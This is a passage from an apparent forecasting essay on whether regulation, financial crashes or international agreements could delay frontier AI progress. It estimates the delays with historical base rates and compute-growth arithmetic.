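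After a severe shock, use or new production of past technologies halved in roughly 20 to 40 percent of cases, after correcting for the overrepresentation of famous failures. This rate may be too low for AI, because several proposals target development instead of use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe applications. The American drug law of 1962 had a similar effect, since new drugs became much rarer while prescriptions kept rising. If falls in new products also count as contractions, the total is 11 in 16 cases, or roughly 30 to 50 percent after the same correction.

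The rate may also be too high, because demand for AI is growing much faster than demand for most of the historical technologies was. The 30 percent in the table is a compromise.

### Could the work move to another country?

Bitcoin miners survived China's ban by shipping their machines abroad. AI chips are also small and expensive, but they need buildings with a lot of electricity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

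The computing power of new AI chips is growing 2.5 times a year worldwide. If China's total computing power grew at that rate and America's stopped growing, China would close the 7.2-fold gap in a little over two years. It would probably take longer, because China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply, according to research cited by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Stewart also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. This smuggling shows that borders are hard to close, but $3 billion is small compared with $1 trillion a year of investment.

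Chinese developers could match frozen American models without matching the American total. Lifland argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. A ban in the United States alone would therefore hold back the world's best models for roughly the length of that lead, plus any time China lost by having nobody to follow.

That second loss could be large. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (train their own models on) and weaker algorithms to steal. An estimated delay of about a year for a one-country contraction allows for both effects.

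The weights of a trained model are easier to move than chips. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, as people kept running Grokster's program after the company closed. These models are already capable. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Copying weights preserves the current level of AI, but training a better model still takes many chips.

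A contraction that bound both the United States and China would need an agreement or a worldwide financial crash. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats AI's need for many chips from one narrow supply chain as a real source of leverage, but is pessimistic about restraint within one country and more pessimistic about international restraint. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the two countries, with verification because neither trusts the other.

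The United States and China show small signs of cooperation. Amodei welcomes a White House agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. He also wants to keep American export controls and insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

Five of the nine historical contractions were probably worldwide, but mostly because one country or one company made nearly all the product. At least two countries can build strong AI models, so a 25 percent chance that an AI contraction would be worldwide seems more appropriate than the historical rate of about 55 percent.

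### How much of a shock would reach research

If people stopped using AI, capability research would at first speed up, because the computers that served them would be free for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of an AI company that uses 19 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 64 percent for research that makes models more capable. If half the customers left, the company could move the spare machines to that research and increase its computing power by about 15 percent.

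Money would become the limit later. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. With no revenue and no other costs, Anthropic's $131 billion in hand would cover spending at that level for more than three years, or about 15 months if spending kept growing fourfold a year.

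A fall in revenue would therefore threaten the growth of research much more than its current level, and progress has depended on that growth. Similarly, after the telecoms crash, existing cables kept carrying traffic, but companies spent less on new ones.

A law aimed at training would affect research directly, without these steps. The table therefore shows nearly complete pass-through for a contraction that binds both countries, since the most likely cause would be an agreement to restrict training. If a contraction binds only one country, developers in the other keep spending.

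### From lost computing to lost time

Training compute is the number of calculations that developers use to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability they get from each calculation. Multiplying the two gives effective compute. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year and efficiency grows 3 times, effective compute grows 13.5 times a year. In logarithms the two growth rates add:

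ln 4.5 + ln 3 = 1.50 + 1.10 = 2.60 a year

Halving the growth of compute, in logarithms, loses 0.75 a year, or 1.50 over two years. At the normal rate, 1.50 is 0.58 years of progress, so the slowdown costs about seven months. Stopping the growth of compute for two years loses 3.0 and costs about 14 months. The general rule is

delay = (growth lost) / (normal growth per year)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute is growing five times a year. The best recent estimate of efficiency growth is about 3.5 times a year, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Using these rates hardly changes the answers, which depend much more on the assumptions about where algorithmic progress comes from.

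| Assumption | Compute growth halved for two years | Compute growth stopped for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 4.5 times a year, algorithms 3 times | 7 months | 14 months |
| Compute 5 times, algorithms 3.5 times | 7 months | 13 months |
| As above, but AI help doubles total growth | 3 months | 7 months |
| Algorithms need compute and staff | 11 months | 22 months |
| Algorithms need only compute | 12 months | 24 months |

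The estimate of 3.5 times a year has a 95 percent range of about 2 to 37. Across that range, a two-year stop would delay AI progress by 7 to 17 months if improving algorithms didn't require compute.

The last two rows use Whitfill and colleagues' model. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also take compute. In the model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute:

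growth of efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth halves all progress, so two years at half speed lose a full year of progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model and let their number keep growing, halving compute growth cut progress by about 45 percent instead of 50. The last column overstates the loss somewhat, because algorithms would keep improving for a while after compute stopped growing.

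Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If horizon growth depends on compute growth, it would slow when compute growth slows.

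To test the relationship, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods. The time horizon rose with training compute along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, with similar slopes in both families. A single shared slope explained about 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after adjusting for how efficiently developers had used their compute. However, the line flattened a little at the top, and two families are too few to settle whether the relationship holds generally.

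The forecast used OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under the forecast, a model that can do a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that can do it 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays grow, to seven years instead of two for a one-week horizon.

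The forecast's starting point is already out of date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study that introduced the measure, estimated that a one-month horizon was about eight doublings beyond OpenAI's o1 model, or 4.8 years at the old pace. Kokotajlo (2026) reported in April that two of the AI Futures Project's forecasters had cut their estimates of the doubling time to 4 and 4.5 months. At four months each, eight doublings would take 2.7 years, so developers would reach a one-month horizon in 2027, before a slowdown starting in 2028 could delay it.

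Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI can't speed up its own development without more compute. That assumption has weakened. According to Globaia, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI helping researchers and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. If the rate of total progress has doubled while compute grows as before, compute accounts for 28 percent of progress instead of 56 percent, and a compute slowdown causes half as much delay. The third row of the table shows this case.

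That argument has two limits. AI systems that do research run on the same chips as the experiments, so a cut in compute also reduces their help. And some algorithms are only useful in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a tenth in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If compute stopped growing, developers would never reach the larger gain. Davidson expects this to slow progress only slightly, because companies probably re-measure the value of their algorithms every few months, at close to their current scale.

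### A single cut and an end to growth

A single halving counts as a contraction, but it delays progress only slightly in a field that grows this fast. If research compute halves once and then resumes growing, its natural log falls by ln 2 = 0.69. That is three months of progress at current rates, or about five months if algorithmic progress depends on compute. If compute stops growing for ten years, the delay is between 5.6 and 10 years. The historical contractions were of this second kind, since none of the seven that are old enough to judge regained its old level within ten years. The eight-year delay in the chain is close to the middle of that range of delays.

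Larsen and Dean's proposal offers a check on the arithmetic. They suggest that companies cap capabilities research at 15 percent of their compute from January 2027, and estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI) by about a year. Cutting that share from 64 to 15 percent divides research compute by 4.3. The simple rule then gives a delay of six months, and the version in which algorithms depend on compute gives 11 months. The 11-month figure is close to their estimate partly by luck, because Larsen and Dean expect AI to be speeding up research by then and Whitfill and colleagues' model rules that out.

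Developers can also make up part of a delay afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training leads to rapid progress later only if governments suddenly lift it or developers evade it, and if progress can then largely catch up. Catching up is more likely after a legal shock than after a financial one. Under a cap like Larsen and Dean's, companies would keep buying chips to serve customers and could switch them to training when the cap ended, whereas after a crash those chips would not have been built.

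### Estimates for smaller slowdowns

The AI Futures Project has a model that simulates how fast AI would take over AI research. Lifland used it to estimate the effect of the steps that Amodei has announced or proposed. Gould and Bostock ran it independently in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

| Step | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
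|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model in research | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

The first two columns of results are Lifland's medians, and the last is Gould and Bostock's. A waiting period causes a delay longer than the period itself because it applies to every new model in turn. The total delay is still only a few months, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

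In the model, the six-week delay to pretraining sets capability back by only about 6 percent of that time, or two and a half days, because research on algorithms and the training of existing models continue throughout. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the setback. A shock can therefore have very little effect on capability even when it delays the largest single step in building an AI system.

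The type of rule matters as well as its strength. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by two members of the same group, finds that a cap on research compute slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has more of its effect later. All these figures come from one model, and its builders say its uncertainty is high.

### What forecasters expected of regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, judged that regulation was unlikely to stop AI from raising world economic growth to 30 percent a year. They argued that countries would want AI for their own security and its enormous economic gains, and that better algorithms and cheaper chips would keep lowering the cost of training until only worldwide surveillance could enforce a ban. They expected AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which is imperfect, more than the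 regulation of nuclear energy.

During the Industrial Revolution, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left anyway. Parliament gave up the policy in the 1840s.

Erdil and Besiroglu named three ways regulation might still constrain AI: limits on large training runs, bans on particular uses, and copyright rulings that block access to training data. None has slowed frontier AI so far. The proposed American ban on superintelligence is only a bill, the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk uses, and the judge in the lawsuit that book writers brought against Anthropic ruled that training on books was lawful. But Erdil and Besiroglu were asking whether regulation would prevent explosive growth for several decades. They accepted that it might delay AI's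 economic impact, so a delay of a few years would not contradict them.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They gave a 70 percent chance of avoiding derailment by regulation and a 95 percent chance of avoiding derailment by a severe depression. The other derailments they considered were wars, pandemics and delays that AI itself might cause.

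Their answer was 0.4 percent, and regulation had little effect on it. Multiplying the probabilities of the five technology and manufacturing steps alone gives about 1.1 percent, and including the five derailments divides that by 2.7. Removing regulation from the list would raise the final answer only to about 0.6 percent. They conceded that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but believed they had properly conditioned each one on those before it.

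The estimate of a 5 percent chance that a severe depression delays transformative AI past 2043 comes from a base rate. If such a depression occurs once in 200 years, there is about a 10 percent chance of one in 20 years, and perhaps half would cause that delay. Crashes confined to one industry, such as the telecoms crash, are more common and could harm AI development as much, so 5 percent is probably too low for all economic shocks combined.

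Since then, AI has advanced far faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's technical steps implied, and deliberate restraint, which forecasters had listed as an obstacle, has become a policy that some of them want. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Four months later Amodei, who runs one of the leading developers, still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. Regulation is a larger part of the uncertainty in 2026 than it was in 2023 because the other obstacles have shrunk.

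### Does the analogy with past technologies hold?

Frontier AI has much in common with the technologies that recovered quickly. Developers can copy their work as files. At least two rival countries can build strong models, and each fears that the other will get ahead. Demand is high, and Anthropic's customers wanted more than it could supply. Armies and intelligence agencies want the technology for themselves. Video recorders and Bitcoin mining had two or three of these advantages and were growing again within a year.

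But frontier AI looks more like nuclear construction in that a few companies make the best models, each new model is a very large project, and those companies depend on investors. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors unsure of their returns will fund growth in steps and wait to see each result, and that larger projects take longer to finish, which delays the next step. A financial shock during one of those waits could do lasting damage, as the slowdown in electricity demand did when American utilities had reactors half-built.

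Frontier developers may also slow without any shock. Their computing can grow fivefold a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold only because they use a minority of the world's AI chips. If their growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, two years at that rate would delay them by about six months under the simple rule, or about ten if algorithmic progress depended on compute. That slowdown belongs in the ordinary forecast, and adding it again as a shock would count it twice.

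A shock would be less likely to reduce the use of AI or the know-how behind it, because model weights can be copied and countries compete. Growth in the best performance is more vulnerable because it depends on a few producers, large projects and nervous investors. AI could therefore follow American nuclear power, where electricity output kept rising for years after orders for new plants stopped. More than a billion people could go on using AI while the most capable models barely improved.

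### The late tail

A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone is a range of dates, and a rare but long delay moves the late end of that range much more than the middle. The table shows this for two hypothetical forecasters, one who expects fast progress and one who expects slow progress. Each row gives the number of years after the end of 2026 by which the milestone has a 50 percent and a 90 percent chance of arriving. The forecasts follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates. The shock comes in mid-2028 and has no effect if the milestone arrives first.

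| Forecast | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, no shocks | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Fast, rough values from the chain | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Fast, high values | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| Slow, no shocks | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Slow, rough values from the chain | 4.3 | 12.9 |
| Slow, high values | 4.7 | 14.0 |

The rough values give an 11 percent chance of a one-year delay and a 4 percent chance of an eight-year delay. Under the high values, a severe shock is certain and 40 percent of such shocks cause a contraction, which raises the two chances to 30 and 10 percent.

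For the fast forecaster, the rough values move the median by about five weeks and the 90 percent date by about eight months. The high values move the median by five months and the 90 percent date by two and a half years. The slow forecaster's median moves more, by three to nine months, because more of that forecast lies after the shock.

These changes to the median are small compared with the effect of ordinary news about AI. Kokotajlo reported that the AI Futures Project's median dates for its main milestones moved about a year and a half earlier in one quarter, mostly because of new test results. A forecaster who expects AI to replace the best researchers in 2027 can almost ignore the historical rate when giving the most likely date.

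The late end of the range needs more care. The fast forecaster, ignoring shocks, would give a 2 percent chance that the milestone has not been reached by the end of 2035. The rough values raise that to 4 percent, and the high values to 8 percent.
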